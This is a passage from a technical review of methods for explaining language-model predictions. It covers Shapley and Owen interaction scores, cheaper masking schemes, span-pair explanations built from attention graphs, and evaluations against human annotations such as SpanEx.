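Keeping most of the prompt permanently visible can make the search feasible. Lou and colleagues excluded words such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, then picked ten of the remaining words at random. This misses any interaction that involves an unpicked word. If a prompt has 30 eligible words, the chance that all the words in a given pair are picked is about 10%, and for a given triple it is about 3%. Missing interactions matters less for comparing models, which was Lou and colleagues' purpose, than for explaining one particular answer. Zhang and colleagues say that fewer than ten well-chosen pieces of text are often enough to capture how a model reaches its prediction.

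Words that are never masked can also affect the interactions among the others. Qin and colleagues tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, masking only words in the question and the options and leaving the surrounding template visible. They made trivial changes to the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers" or doubling a colon. In one example, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. When the change of template altered the model's answer, about half of the strong interactions switched sign, and at most 7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Most strong interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

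High-order interactions were the least stable, perhaps partly because small changes in many scores add up in a high-order interaction even if the model treats the words in much the same way. Whatever the cause, interactions measured against one fixed background may not carry over to another.

For longer instructions, Qin and colleagues also merged related words into phrases. One 30-word instruction asks the model to pick out the bald or balding characters from a list of names from *The X-Files*. Testing every combination of masked words would take about 1.07 billion runs. They left words such as "from" and "the" in the background and treated each full name as one unit, along with phrases such as "bald or balding". This reduced the search to 13 units and 8,192 masks. At a tenth of a second per run, it would take 14 minutes instead of 3.4 years.

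## Masking larger units and nested blocks

Merging 30 words into 13 units makes it practical to run every mask on a short instruction. A 1,000-word document divided the same way would still have hundreds of units, far too many to run every mask. For longer texts, researchers also limit which units a mask may hide together. Every such limit makes some interactions impossible to measure, so each method assumes that the interactions it leaves out don't matter.

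### From paragraphs down to words

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* presents MExGen, which uses a grammatical parser to divide a text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. MExGen starts with large units and scores each one by masking. It then splits only the few highest-scoring units into smaller ones and scores again. The simplest version removes one unit at a time. Another version, C-LIME, fits a linear model to 5 or 10 masked runs per unit. In both, the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units.

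Suppose a 1,000-word document has ten paragraphs, each with five sentences of 20 words. Masking each word in turn takes 1,000 runs. Going from coarse to fine might take 10 runs for the paragraphs, 10 for the sentences in the two most influential paragraphs, and 40 for the words in the two most influential sentences, for a total of 60. The reduction is much larger for interactions between words. The document has 499,500 pairs of words, but the 40 remaining words form only 780.

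*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) timed a similar search from documents to sentences to words. It estimated Shapley values, which are Shapley interactions for single units. With ten documents and 100 random orderings of the units, scoring every token for one question took 20.3 hours on T5-XXL, a Google language model. The coarse-to-fine search took between 2.0 and 4.8 hours, depending on the score threshold for searching inside a document or sentence.

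This kind of search works only if an important sentence makes its whole paragraph score highly. Liu and colleagues checked this on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the drop from removing a whole paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the drops from removing its sentences one by one.

That is good support for typical paragraphs, but strong interactions inside a few paragraphs could break the pattern there while the correlation stayed high. The same problem arises inside a phrase. Hiding "never fails" lowers the invented score from earlier by only 1 point, so a search could easily leave the phrase unsplit and miss the 8-point interaction between its two words.

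Redundancy between paragraphs causes a similar problem. If two paragraphs state the same fact, removing one leaves the other, so neither scores high enough for the search to continue inside it. Two paragraphs that are only useful together are easier to find, because removing either one causes a large drop.

### The Owen value for four words

Another way to save runs is to keep the small units but arrange them in blocks. The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, adapts the Shapley value to this arrangement.

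If all units start hidden and are revealed one at a time, a unit's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when that unit is revealed, taken over all possible orders. The Owen value is the same average, but only over orders that reveal every unit in one block before starting the next.

The four-word review "not funny, never dull" can be split into two blocks, "not funny" and "never dull". When "not" is revealed, "never dull" must be either completely hidden or completely visible, and "funny" may be hidden or visible. That makes four equally likely cases.

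| "never dull" | "funny" | Effect of adding "not" |
|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | −1 |
| hidden | visible | −5 |
| visible | hidden | −2 |
| visible | visible | −4 |

The Owen value of "not" is the average, −3. Its Shapley value would also include four cases in which only one of "never" and "dull" is visible.

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, give the general formula. For a unit $i$ in a block $G$, where the text has $K$ blocks,

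$$\phi_i=\sum_{T}\frac{1}{K\binom{K-1}{|T|}}\sum_{S\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{|G|\binom{|G|-1}{|S|}}\big[v(T\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup S)\big].$$

Here $T$ is any selection of whole blocks other than $G$, and $|T|$ is the number of blocks in it. (The paper prints the binomial coefficients in the numerators, but the weights add up to one only if they are in the denominators.)

The formula uses only masks that leave at most one block partly visible. For the four-word review, these are 12 of the 16 possible masks. The other four show one word from each block, and the model's scores on them do not affect any Owen value. One of these four, which shows only "funny" and "dull", is needed to measure how "not" and "never" interact in the full text.

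### Do 50 units take 4,096 runs?

Blocks can contain smaller blocks. Zhou and colleagues, who work with images and tables, consider 50 units arranged as two large blocks, each containing five small blocks of five units. They say this nesting reduces the number of evaluations from $2^{50}$ to $2^{2+5+5}=4{,}096$. This figure is the product of the numbers of subsets at each level, so it shows how the number of evaluations grows but isn't an exact count.

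For a single unit, the other large block, each of the four other small blocks, and each of the four other units in the same small block can be either hidden or visible. That gives $2^{1+4+4}=512$ cases. Each case needs two scores, so one unit takes 1,024 runs.

Scoring all 50 units takes more, though many of the runs overlap. The total can be built up from the smallest blocks:

- A small block of five units has 32 masks, and 30 of them leave it partly visible.
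- A large block has 32 masks that leave every small block whole, and 5 × 30 × 16 = 2,400 that leave one partly visible, for a total of 2,432.
- The full set has 4 masks that leave both large blocks whole, and 2 × 2,430 × 2 = 9,720 that leave one partly visible, for a total of 9,724.

So the real cost of scoring everything is more than twice the stated figure. It is still about 100 billion times smaller than $2^{50}$.

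A tree that splits every block in two can need even fewer runs. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a balanced tree with $d$ levels of splits, the number of runs grows as $4^d$, in proportion to $n^2$. Counting masks as above gives exactly $(2n^2+4)/3$ runs, or 2,732 for 64 units.

The saving depends on the tree being balanced. If each split separates one word from all the rest, the tree rules out no masks, because a single word can't be partly visible, and the number of masks is again $2^n$. English grammar tends to produce lopsided trees, so a tree that follows the grammar closely could lose much of the saving.

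The tree is also poorly suited to measuring interactions between pairs of words. In a balanced tree of 64 words, the permitted masks can measure the interactions of only 32 of the 2,016 word pairs, the ones that share a smallest block. Hiding every single word and every pair would take 2,081 runs and measure all 2,016 interactions in the full text. The tree takes far fewer runs than exact Shapley values, but it still takes more than 2,081 and measures fewer pair interactions.

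### PartitionSHAP

PartitionSHAP, part of the widely used SHAP software package, computes Owen values on a binary tree. As Rashid and colleagues describe it, the program explores only part of the tree, using a fixed number of masked runs. It repeatedly splits the block with the largest total value, and each split takes two runs. When no runs are left, it divides the value of each unsplit block equally among its units. A block whose parts cancel out may therefore never be split, as in the coarse-to-fine search.

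*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* compares PartitionSHAP with MExGen and gives PartitionSHAP at least as many runs as MExGen. The test removes the highest-scoring text first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measures how much the output changes. MExGen did better on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The biggest gap was for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where MExGen's best version scored 57.0 and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5.

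Even removing one MExGen unit at a time beat PartitionSHAP on the same seven combinations. Choosing sensible units may therefore have mattered more than using elaborate masks. Similarly, Rashid and colleagues located the relevant object in images in fewer runs with blocks that followed colours and shapes than with blocks from a fixed grid. Neither comparison tested whether the methods found interactions, since both ranked parts of the input by their individual scores.

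### Dividing credit within generated text

Owen values can also show which parts of a model's own output were good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model gives each complete response a single score, and the language model is trained on that score with no information about which words contributed to it. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the score among parts of the response. It defines $v(S)$ as the reward for the response with everything outside $S$ replaced by blanks.

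Cao and colleagues use tokens as the units in short responses, grammatical phrases in medium ones and sentences in long ones. They arrange the units in a tree and compute Owen values with the SHAP package, which they say reduces the number of runs from $2^n$ to roughly $n^2$.

Training on these finer rewards raised the average test reward from 1.60 to 4.35 for summaries and from 6.86 to 9.27 for positive film reviews. An AI judge preferred the new summaries to those from standard training 61.2% of the time. These results show that the credit was useful for training, but not that it was accurate.

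The size of the units affected whether the method was worth the computing time. On summaries, scoring phrases produced more reward per hour of computing than an alternative that needs little compute and relies on the reward model's attention weights, but scoring individual tokens produced less. The comparison used only one training run per method, so the results could partly reflect chance. The method requires a reward model that can sensibly score a response with gaps, which rules out checkers that evaluate only the final answer.

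### Hiding or keeping only neighbours

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, slide a window of $w$ units along the text. They try every combination of the units inside the window while everything outside stays visible, and compute Shapley values for those units. A unit's final score is its average Shapley value over the windows that contain it. A window of one unit gives ordinary occlusion, and a window as long as the text gives the full Shapley value.

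There are $n-w+1$ windows with $2^w$ masks each, so a 300-word review with a three-word window takes 2,384 runs. Overlapping windows repeat many masks, so storing and reusing results reduces the total to $(n-w+2)\,2^{w-1}$ runs, or 1,196. Storage helps even more with exact Shapley values, where it reduces the number of runs from $n2^n$ to $2^n$, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten units.

Stored results can be misleading if the model picks its words partly at random, because the same mask could give a different score on another run. Values computed from the stored results add up neatly but don't show how much the model's output varies.

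Naudot and colleagues tested the window on lists of 4 to 10 symptoms, which they gave to GPT-4.1 mini for a diagnosis. With a window of three, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of symptoms, while the time to compute exact values grew exponentially. The window also agreed with the exact values more consistently than removing one symptom at a time did. This was an easy test, though, since a window of three covers nearly a third of even the longest list.

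In a long text, the window never hides two distant words together. For the Rodney King claim, "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County" would usually be too far apart for the window to cover both. Each phrase could still get a high score, because the window hides it while the other stays visible, but the scores would not show that the two are linked. They also would not show redundancy between distant passages.

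Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, had already limited masks to neighbouring words, but with the rest of the text hidden. L-Shapley scores a word by trying every combination of the words up to $k$ places away. This takes about $2^{2k}n$ runs, or 4,800 for a 300-word review with $k=2$. C-Shapley considers only unbroken runs of words around the word it is scoring, with and without that word. It takes about $(k+1)^2n$ runs, or 2,700 for the same review. (MExGen has a version called L-SHAP that hides only neighbours and keeps the rest visible, the reverse of the original.)

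Chen and colleagues prove that the average error of L-Shapley is small if a word has little statistical dependence on words outside its neighbourhood, given the nearby words and the model's output. That assumption may be reasonable for the sentiment of a review, but in fact-checking, researchers often want to find out whether distant words are linked.

Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization, a method from Nath and colleagues, also keeps only neighbouring units. It trains language models to write product searches, scoring each phrase by how well the search engine performs when given only an unbroken run of phrases from the query. A typical query of five to eight phrases takes 13 to 40 evaluations, while trying every combination would take 32 to 256.

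A phrase's score is the unweighted average of the improvements it makes when added to one end of a run of adjacent phrases. Despite the name, this is not a standard Owen value, which requires nested blocks and particular weights. If three phrases help only when all three are present, the middle one gets no credit, because the method never adds it to the two outer phrases. The Shapley value would give each phrase a third of the credit.

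The method also measures the effect of keeping a phrase, which can differ from the effect of removing it. In a search for a "waterproof rain jacket", either "waterproof" or "rain" might be enough to find suitable jackets. Each would score well when kept with "jacket", although removing either one from the full query would change little. Conversely, a phrase that helps only together with a distant one looks useless in a short run, even though removing it from the full query would make the results much worse.

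The table compares these limits for a 64-word text, counting each distinct mask once. The windows and runs cover up to five words. The last column counts the pairs whose interaction can be measured against at least one background.

| What the masks may do | Runs | Measurable pairs, out of 2,016 |
|---|---|---|
| Hide any words | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2,016 |
| Hide one or two words | 2,081 | 2,016 |
| Follow a balanced binary tree | 2,732 | 32 |
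| Hide words within a window (llmSHAP) | 976 | 246 |
| Keep only words within a window (L-Shapley) | 976 | 246 |
| Keep an unbroken run, with or without one word (C-Shapley) | 555 | 246 |
| Keep an unbroken run (Nath and colleagues) | 311 | 246 |

The sliding window and L-Shapley use the same number of masks because each mask in one set hides exactly the words that a mask in the other leaves visible. Their results can still differ greatly, since the sliding window uses nearly complete texts and L-Shapley uses fragments of at most five words.

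### Is unbroken text more natural?

Keeping neighbouring words together is faster and also makes the masked text less garbled. Models learn from ordinary writing, so their scores on garbled text may be a poor guide to how they handle the original. Chen and colleagues give the example "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." To score "not", L-Shapley may run the model on "It not heartwarming", which hardly anyone would write, while C-Shapley avoids that fragment.

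But C-Shapley uses the same fragment when scoring "is", because removing "is" from "It is not heartwarming" leaves "It not heartwarming". Unbroken text can be odd too, since a run chosen without regard to grammar might contain only "heartwarming or", which is arguably less natural than a whole review with two distant words missing.

Nath and colleagues give the most striking evidence for using unbroken text. When they allowed phrases to combine words from anywhere in the query, search quality after training fell from 0.782 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. Strange queries may well have contributed to the drop. Allowing any combination also means that a limited number of samples has to cover many more possibilities, which makes the credit estimates noisier. The experiment can't separate the two causes.

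The MExGen results suggest that closeness to the original text matters more than whether the hidden units are neighbours. C-LIME, which hides only a few units at a time, beat an ordinary version of LIME, which often hides many, when both used the same units and the same number of runs. C-LIME can hide units that are far apart, while MExGen's L-SHAP hides only neighbours, and each did better than the other on four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. However, the test removes only a small part of the text, which favours methods that do the same.

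### Making each run cheaper

Researchers can also reduce the computation in each run without changing the masks. Sharing the computation for inputs that begin the same way in theory halves the total needed to remove each piece in turn, and Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.6 times.

The savings can be even larger for pairs. A run that hides two words is identical to the run that hides only the first of them, up to the second hidden word. Reusing that computation saves about two-thirds of the work on average if the hidden words are spread evenly through the text.

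Different masks often lead to the same answer, so Enouen and colleagues first check, in a single step, whether the model would repeat any answer it has already given. They generate a new answer only if it would not. This cut the running time of their fastest coarse-to-fine search on T5-XXL from 1.96 hours to 1.10.

The savings were far larger on a model that processes each document separately before combining them. The program can process every document once and then try different combinations, which cut the time to score whole documents from 5.25 minutes to 8.5 seconds. Much of that gain came from handling 100 combinations at once, since handling them one at a time took 2.75 minutes.

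The masked text can also be run through an existing smaller language model instead of the one under study. This differs from using a proxy fitted to the results of masked runs. Liu and colleagues generated answers with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, then used smaller Llama models to measure how removing each sentence changed the probability of those answers. The correlation with the large model's scores was 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter one.

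The stand-in can also select which sentences to test on the large model. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-scoring sentences included 85% of those that stood out for the large model.

Liu and colleagues made scoring more than 300 times faster by combining small models, shared beginnings and the paragraph-first search. Explaining a response then took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

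Those tests removed only one piece of text at a time. Two models could agree closely on single sentences and still disagree about which sentences work together. Even if the full 300-fold saving carried over to interactions, combinatorial growth would limit how much longer the text could be. If the time for each run is proportional to the length of the text, the same total computing time would cover all pairs in a text about seven times as long, but all groups of five in one only about 2.6 times as long.

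## Building span pairs from a graph of token pairs

Taking one from each text, two 20-token texts contain 44,100 pairs of spans but only 400 pairs of tokens. Ray Choudhury and colleagues therefore score the token pairs first and assemble spans afterwards. They build a graph with tokens as nodes and pair scores as edge weights. Then they apply community detection, which divides the graph into groups of nodes with dense links within groups and sparse links between them. Neighbouring tokens in the same group become a span.

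The method doesn't need to run the model on masked inputs, because the pair scores come from numbers the model already computes when making its prediction. But those numbers don't measure how masking words changes the output.

### From attention to a graph

A language model updates its representation of a token by mixing in information from other tokens, in proportions called attention weights. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights. Ray Choudhury and colleagues take the weights from a single head in the last layer rather than averaging the heads, because different heads capture different relations between words.

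They try two ways of choosing the head. Their models end in a linear classifier, which reads one vector $c$ that represents the whole input. They cut this vector into equal slices, one for each head, and cut the classifier's weights $u$ for the predicted class in the same way. One method, Classifier Weight, gives head $j$ the score

$$\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(c_{j,i})\,u_{j,i}$$

and picks the head with the highest score. The other, Scalar Mix, freezes the model, trains a small classifier on a weighted mixture of the slices, and picks the head whose slice gets the most weight. Classifier Weight can pick a different head for each example, while Scalar Mix picks one for the whole model.

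Both methods assume that each slice of the vector belongs to one head, which is doubtful. In the standard BERT design, which their models follow, each layer multiplies the combined output of its heads by a matrix and processes the result further, which mixes the heads together before the output reaches the classifier. Classifier Weight also ignores the size of each component of $c$, so a component of 0.01 counts as much as one of 10.

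Ray Choudhury and colleagues keep only the chosen head's attention weights between tokens in different texts, so every edge of the graph runs from one text to the other. Each pair of tokens has two edges because each token can attend to the other.

### Grouping the tokens

Cutting as little edge weight as possible is not a useful way to divide the graph, because a single group containing everything cuts nothing. Modularity instead compares the weight inside each group with the weight expected there if the edges fell at random and every token kept its total weight:

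$$Q=\sum_C\left[\frac{W_C}{W}-\frac{D_C^{\text{out}}\,D_C^{\text{in}}}{W^2}\right]$$

Here $W$ is the total weight of the edges, and $W_C$ is the weight of the edges inside group $C$. $D_C^{\text{out}}$ is the total weight of the edges that start at tokens in $C$, wherever they end, and $D_C^{\text{in}}$ is the total weight of the edges that end at tokens in $C$. A single group containing every token has a modularity of zero.

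The Louvain algorithm, which Blondel and colleagues published in 2008, looks for a division with high modularity. Every token starts in a group of its own. The algorithm goes through the tokens and moves each one into the neighbouring group that raises $Q$ the most, until no move raises it. It then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process. Moving a lone token $i$ into group $C$ changes the modularity by

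$$\Delta Q=\frac{w_{i,C}}{W}-\frac{d_i^{\text{out}}D_C^{\text{in}}+d_i^{\text{in}}D_C^{\text{out}}}{W^2},$$

where $w_{i,C}$ is the weight between the token and the group, counting both directions, and $d_i^{\text{out}}$ and $d_i^{\text{in}}$ are the token's own totals.

Take the premise "Two women run" and the hypothesis "Men walk". The invented weights below add up both directions.

| | "Men" | "walk" |
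|---|---|---|
| "Two" | 2 | 0 |
| "women" | 4 | 1 |
| "run" | 0 | 3 |

The total weight $W$ is 10. If attention is equally strong in both directions, the gain simplifies to $w/W-dD/(2W^2)$, where $w$ is the weight between the token and the group, $d$ is the token's total weight, and $D$ is the group's total weight.

Suppose "Two" has already joined "Men", so their group has a total weight of 2 + 6 = 8. The algorithm now considers "women", which has a total weight of 5. Adding it to their group would raise the modularity by 4/10 − (5 × 8)/200 = 0.2. Joining it with "walk" would change the modularity by 1/10 − (5 × 4)/200 = 0. So "women" joins "Two" and "Men". Next, "run" joins "walk" for a gain of 0.24, and no further move raises the modularity. The final modularity is 0.355.

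"Two" and "women" have no edge between them, because they are in the same text. They are grouped together only because both have strong links to "Men".

### From groups to span pairs

Within each group, the method joins neighbouring tokens from the same text into spans. It then pairs spans from one text with spans from the other and scores each pair by adding up the edge weights between their tokens. The explanation is the list of pairs ranked by score. In the example, the pair "Two women" and "Men" scores 6, and the pair "run" and "walk" scores 3.

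Averaging the weights instead of adding them favours shorter spans, so it can change the ranking. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein describe the score as an average in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2025), the later version of their 2024 paper that distinguished token, token-pair and span-pair explanations. In the example, both span pairs average 3 per token pair. If the weight between "Two" and "Men" were 1 instead of 2, "run" with "walk" would rank first by average but second by sum.

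This procedure has no rule that keeps a phrase together. If "Two" had its weight of 2 with "walk" instead of "Men", "Two" would be grouped with "run" and "walk". The explanation would then pair "women" with "Men" and leave "Two" as a fragment. Ray Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that a span may start or end partway through a phrase.

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, applied the method to health claims and checked 150 span pairs by hand. In 35 pairs, at least one span was incomplete, such as "D" for "vitamin D", or too vague to mean much, such as "is not". They suggest adding mild constraints to the community detection, but have not tested this.

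One such constraint might be an extra edge between neighbouring tokens in the same text. In the altered example, an edge of weight 3 between "Two" and "women" is enough to put them back together. The gain from placing "Two" with "women" and "Men" is then 0.05, compared with 0.02 for placing it with "run" and "walk". Much heavier edges would risk merging unrelated words just because they are adjacent.

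The method also places each token in only one group, so it can't pair "two women" with "two men" and also "women" with "men". The annotators in Ray Choudhury and colleagues' study did mark pairs at both levels.

### Attention is not a measured effect

An attention weight shows how much one token draws on another, not how much the output depends on either. In the BERT-style models that Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested, the last-layer weights between words have no effect on the prediction. The classifier uses only the vector of a special marker at the start of the input, and in the last layer that vector depends on the marker's own attention to the other tokens. For example, the last-layer attention from "women" to "Men" changes only the vector for "women", which the classifier doesn't use.

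The weights may still be useful clues because the last layer computes them from the vectors from earlier layers, where the model has already combined the two texts. Words that the model related in those layers may well attend to each other in the last one, but this needs testing.

The evidence so far is mixed. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein found that attention and Shapley values were generally better than gradients at identifying text whose removal changed the prediction. But Sun also reports that attention did little to show which part of a supplied context a model had taken its answer from.

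Ray Choudhury and colleagues point out that any method that scores pairs of tokens can supply the graph's weights, not just attention.

### Other ways to weight the edges

Occlusion can measure the interaction between two tokens directly. For two 20-token texts, measuring all 400 cross-text pairs takes 441 runs of the model: one on the full text, 40 that hide one token and 400 that hide two. Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu introduced in 2020, uses occlusion to detect interactions between pairs, then sorts the tokens into groups so that tokens interact only within their own group.

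These measurements capture real effects on the output, but some are negative. For example, two copies of the same fact can have an interaction of −5. Modularity requires weights of zero or more, so the graph can use absolute values, but it then no longer shows whether two words reinforce or duplicate each other.

Integrated Hessians (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in a token's vector. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which scores each token by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Because this score varies smoothly with the input, Integrated Hessians can apply the same procedure to the score to measure how strongly one token affects the importance of another. The method needs no masked runs, but it requires access to the model's internals.

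Masoomi, Hill and colleagues introduced bivariate Shapley values in 2022. Sun and colleagues give the value of token $i$ in the presence of token $j$ as

$$\phi(i\mid j)=\sum_{\substack{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}\\ j\in S}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

This is the part of $i$'s ordinary Shapley value that comes from orders in which $j$ precedes $i$. To score the pair, Sun and colleagues average $\phi(i\mid j)$ and $\phi(j\mid i)$.

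This value differs from the interaction that the four-score formula measures. Suppose two words independently add 2 and 3 points. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so the two values are 1 and 1.5, and the pair scores 1.25 although its interaction is zero. Suppose instead that a text consists of two copies of a fact worth 5 points. Either copy adds nothing once the other is visible, so the pair scores zero although its interaction is −5. A heavy edge may therefore mean only that both tokens matter separately, and strongly redundant tokens may have no edge between them.

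| Source of the weights | What a weight measures | Cost for two 20-token texts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | How much one token draws on another in one head | One ordinary run |
| Pairwise occlusion | How much hiding one token changes the effect of the other | 441 runs |
| Integrated Hessians | How strongly one token affects the importance of another | Repeated gradient calculations |
| Bivariate Shapley values | What one token adds in orders where the other comes first | 1.1 × 10¹² runs if exact, so researchers estimate them |

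### Three tokens that act together

Even perfectly measured pair interactions can't identify an interaction among three tokens. One model might add 6 points only when three particular words are all visible, while another adds 6 points for each visible pair of those words. With the full text visible, every pair has an interaction of 6 in both models, so both produce the same graph. But hiding one word lowers the score by 6 points in the first model and by 12 in the second.

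Suppose two of the words form a span in one text and the third is in the other. Adding the edge weights gives this span pair a score of 12 in both models. The true interaction between the two spans is 12 in the second model but 6 in the first, where the sum counts the same effect twice.

Correcting such a score takes only a few runs. Once the graph has produced a shortlist, measuring the interaction of each span pair takes four scores, one of which is shared by all pairs, so checking the top three pairs takes at most ten runs. The graph is then used to choose what to occlude. This method can't recover a three-way interaction if the tokens involved never reach the shortlist.

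GMASK, from Hanjie Chen and colleagues (2021), learns masks for whole groups of related words drawn from both sentences, instead of assembling groups from pair scores. Ray Choudhury and colleagues object that the words in a group can come from anywhere, so they may not form phrases a reader can understand.

### Testing against human annotations

Ray Choudhury and colleagues had people mark span pairs in 7,071 examples, which form a dataset called SpanEx. Of these, 3,206 come from FEVER and 3,865 from SNLI, a dataset of premises and hypotheses. The annotators labelled each pair as synonyms, antonyms, or a general term and a more specific one. A contradiction had to contain at least one pair of antonyms. If the premise implied the hypothesis, every part of the hypothesis had to match something equivalent or more specific in the premise.

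Annotators often disagreed about where spans begin and end, so there is often no single correct boundary for an automatic method to find. Among the larger spans in SNLI, all three annotators marked exactly the same pair in only 24% of cases, and 52% of pairs came from a single annotator. When one shared token in each span was enough to count as a match, full agreement rose to 65%.

Agreement about relations was much higher. For pairs that all three annotators marked identically, Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) ranged from 0.71 to 0.92. The setup produced some of this agreement, because the annotators knew the correct answer for each example and the rules restricted which relations they could use with that answer.

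Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested whether six fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models depended most on the kinds of relation that people would find decisive, such as antonyms in a contradiction. They compared kinds of relation on several measures, and the decisive one ranked first in 64% of comparisons and elsewhere in the top half in another 31%. The models also depended more on pairs that all three annotators had marked. Two models that did badly on the annotated FEVER examples, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 68.9% and 46.8%, depended least on the decisive pairs.

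The larger FEVER spans were an exception. Random phrases mostly lowered the model's confidence more per token removed than the annotated ones did, perhaps because the long annotated spans contained many irrelevant words. The tests hid both spans of a pair together, so they measured the combined drop in confidence rather than the interaction between the spans.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues report "modest success" with the graph method. They compared its top three span pairs with randomly chosen phrases by keeping or removing each. The models were significantly more accurate when given only the method's spans than when given only the random phrases. But removing the method's spans lowered the predicted class's probability much less than removing the random phrases did. The explanations were therefore often sufficient but not comprehensive, although differences in the amount of text removed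 may have affected the results.

The pairs varied widely in quality. The method sensibly paired "One tan girl" with "a boy" and "ocean waves" with "beach", but it also paired "feeling" with "is" and "while" with "watches".

### Tokens, token pairs and span pairs compared

Sun and colleagues compared the three kinds of explanation, deriving each from Shapley values, attention and gradients. With two models, BERT-base and BART-base, and two datasets, SNLI and FEVER, that gave 12 comparisons. The removal tests hid or kept the same number of tokens for each kind of explanation, so span pairs gained no advantage from their length.

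Single tokens did best on comprehensiveness in 7 of the 12 comparisons, and token pairs did best in the other 5. Span pairs never came first, but they always beat a random choice of the same size, which suggests that unequal lengths explain part of their poor result in the SpanEx tests.

On sufficiency, span pairs were best in 7 comparisons and single tokens in 3. But span pairs and token pairs often failed to beat random choices on FEVER, where the texts are longer. Results on the two tests may differ because a coherent phrase preserves enough meaning for the model to repeat its answer, but also includes less important words that take the place of stronger single tokens.

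Sun and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the outputs of the first, with the explanation marked in its input. Span pairs helped most in at least 9 of the 12 comparisons, raising the F1 score by up to 7.9 points. The largest improvement, 8.3 points, came from single tokens scored with Shapley values.

The source of the pair scores strongly affected how well the explanations matched the SpanEx annotations. For explanations of BERT, the table gives average precision, which measures how highly a method ranks the pairs that people marked.

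| Explanation | SNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Span pairs from attention | 57.4% | 28.1% |
| Span pairs from gradients | 39.4% | 27.5% |
| Span pairs from Shapley values | 30.2% | 19.9% |
| Random span pairs | 33.8% | 19.3% |
| Token pairs from attention | 37.0% | 10.3% |

For BERT, span pairs built from Shapley values matched human annotations about as poorly as random pairs did. For BART, they beat random pairs by 9 points on SNLI and 6 on FEVER. Shapley values, which come from running the model on masked inputs, did comparatively well on comprehensiveness, so resemblance to human annotations is weak evidence that an explanation reflects what the model used.

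Much of the difficulty lies in matching the right spans. When Sun and colleagues ignored the pairing and checked only which tokens an explanation included, attention-based span pairs for BERT on SNLI scored 78.3% and random span pairs scored 77.0%, so choosing plausible tokens proves very little.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the Louvain algorithm itself may limit comprehensiveness, and they propose combining span pairs with single tokens. They used small models and sampled 4,000 examples from each part of each dataset because the experiments required so much computation, especially for Shapley values.

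### Guiding written explanations

Span pairs can also help a model explain its answer in sentences. Models' written explanations often sound convincing without reflecting how the models reached their answers. G-TEx, from Yuan and colleagues, tries to reduce this problem by giving the model a graph of the tokens, token pairs or span pairs that mattered to its prediction.

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tune a model to predict the answer and use its attention weights to find the important parts of the input. They then add a layer, three-quarters of the way through the encoder, that passes information along the graph's edges. Finally, they fine-tune the whole model to write both an answer and an explanation.

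The explanations are tested by inserting random adjectives into the input. If an inserted word changes the answer, the new explanation should mention that word. The table gives the percentage of all examples in which an explanation failed this test. e-SNLI adds written explanations to SNLI, and ComVE involves identifying which of two statements goes against common sense.

| Guidance | e-SNLI, T5 | e-SNLI, BART | ComVE, T5 | ComVE, BART |
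|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 22.5 | 69.0 | 70.5 |
| Tokens | 11.1 | 14.8 | 57.5 | 58.3 |
| Token pairs | 11.0 | 15.7 | 76.9 | 68.1 |
| Span pairs | 10.1 | 14.6 | 76.4 | 63.8 |

Span pairs had the lowest failure rates on e-SNLI, but their lead over single tokens was smaller than the variation between training runs. On ComVE, single tokens were clearly better, and T5's explanations were worse with span pairs than with no guidance. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the task's format. The first part of every ComVE input is the same question, so links between the two parts give little information about what distinguishes one example from another. Their largest reported improvement, 12.2 percentage points, came from single tokens.

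CLUE, the fact-checking method from Sun, Warren and colleagues, uses span pairs to explain why a model is uncertain about a claim. For a claim with two pieces of evidence, it builds three graphs. Two of them each link the claim to one piece of evidence, and the third links the two pieces to each other. The third graph can capture the kind of link between evidence sentences that the Rodney King claim depends on and SpanEx leaves out. But all three graphs contain only pairs, so they can't show that a verdict depends on three spans together.

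CLUE takes the last layer's attention weights between each pair of tokens and averages the two directions. In its models, a token can attend only to earlier ones, so one of the two weights is always zero. The objection to last-layer attention applies here too, because the model computes its answer from the vector at the final position, and attention between earlier tokens in the last layer doesn't affect that vector.

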